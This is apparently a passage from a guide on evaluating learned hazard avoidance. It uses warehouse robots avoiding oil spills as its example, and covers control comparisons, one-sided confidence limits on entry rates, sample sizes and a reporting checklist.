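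| Test | Task-only | Indifferent | Idle | Place | Shine | Spill | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on ordinary trips | 2 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | Nothing |
| Entries with oil on the short route | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Chance |
| Deliveries on the same trips | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Inactivity |
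| Entries after the oil moves | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | A memorised place |
| Crossings of the original spot when clean | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | Inability or a fixed line |
| Crossings of the glossy plastic | 9 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | Avoiding anything shiny |
| Pairs in which the penalised copy avoids oil more than its yoked partner | – | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 (all tied) | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | A source other than penalties for entering |
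| **Verdict** | Baseline | No avoidance | Not tested | Avoids a place | Learned to avoid shine | Learned to avoid spills | |

Running all five robots to the end takes longer than dropping each one as soon as it fails, but it lets the tester check the verdicts against one another. For example, the place robot's crossings of the clean spot confirm what the test with the moved oil suggested.

### Evidence of learning and limits on risk

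The spill robot has passed every test, but the manager still can't conclude that it is safe enough. After 20 clean trips, the highest entry rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

or 13.9%. If the robot's new route took it past the oil 25 times a day, that rate would mean three or four entries a day.

Zhu and Chang obtained the same limit from 20 cases with no false alarms, and they treated this upper bound, not the zero count, as the measure of safety. The result met their standard because they had decided in advance to accept any limit below 20%. A warehouse manager who can accept only one entry per 100 exposures would have to reject the same evidence. *Physical AI* gives a figure equivalent to 16.8% for 20 trials without a failure because it uses a two-sided interval. A tester should therefore state whether a reported limit is one-sided or two-sided.

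The test also leaves it very uncertain how much the robot has improved. *R-BED* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of a safety control cautiously, by dividing the upper limit on harm with the control by the lower limit without it. If we treat learning as the control, the upper limit is 13.9%. The lower limit for the task-only policies, which entered in 8 of 20 trips, is 21.7%. The ratio is 0.64, so on this cautious reading the robot has cut its entry rate by at least 36%. The actual reduction could be close to 100%, but 20 trips are too few to establish that.

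Learning was easy to detect because the baseline rate was high. When harm is rare, comparing two agents can take more trials than putting an upper limit on one agent's risk. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that one model's harm rate was half another's rate of 1%, compared with 299 prompts, all without harm, to put an upper limit of 1% on a single model's rate.

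A low upper limit on risk isn't evidence of learning either. An indifferent robot kept out by a kerb could complete 2,995 trips without an entry, which would put an upper limit of 0.1% on its entry rate for as long as the kerb stayed in place.

The manager can lower the limit for the spill robot by running more trips past the oil. If the two positions are similar enough to combine, the robot's 20 trips at each give no entries in 40 trips and a limit of 7.2%. Lowering the limit to 1% would again take 299 trips without an entry. *R-BED* requires such trials to be independent and to come from real operating conditions, which staged approaches to the oil may not match.

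More trips past the same puddle would also provide little evidence about other puddles. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes this point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, for which the number of objects matters more than the number of runs. The spill robot has encountered one kind of oil in two positions. To support a claim about spills in general, the tester should use many spills that differ in size, colour and substance, even if the robot approaches each one only once.

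### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge which claim the results support. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. That guidance does not cover propensity tests or the interpretation of results, which are both central here.

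Other checklists fill some of the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators how they chose the sample size, whether they stopped early, and how they handled multiple comparisons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) asks designers to acknowledge that passing a test does not guarantee safety against risks the test did not cover. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend describing how the failures happened.

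For a test of learned avoidance, a short report should cover the following, completed here for the spill robot.

| Item | What to report | Spill robot |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | How often comparable agents enter if they have learned nothing about the danger | 8 of 20 trips, from 20 separately trained task-only policies |
| Exposures | How often the danger was within reach | 20 of 20 trips with oil on the short route |
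| Trials | The number of trials and entries, how far trials depend on one another, and when the tester chose the number | 20 trips from ten starts, fixed in advance, with no entries |
| Changes made | What the tester changed about the danger, and what happened | Avoided the oil after it moved; crossed the clean floor and the glossy plastic |
| Task success | How often the agent did its job on the same trials | 19 of 20 deliveries |
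| Training history | What the agent could have learned from, and any comparison with other training | Penalties for entering oil; more avoidance than the yoked copy in 8 of 8 pairs |
| Claim supported | The strongest conclusion the results allow, and the nearest one they don't | Penalties taught it to avoid this oil, with an entry rate of at most 13.9% in the staged test; no support yet for a 1% limit or for other kinds of spill |
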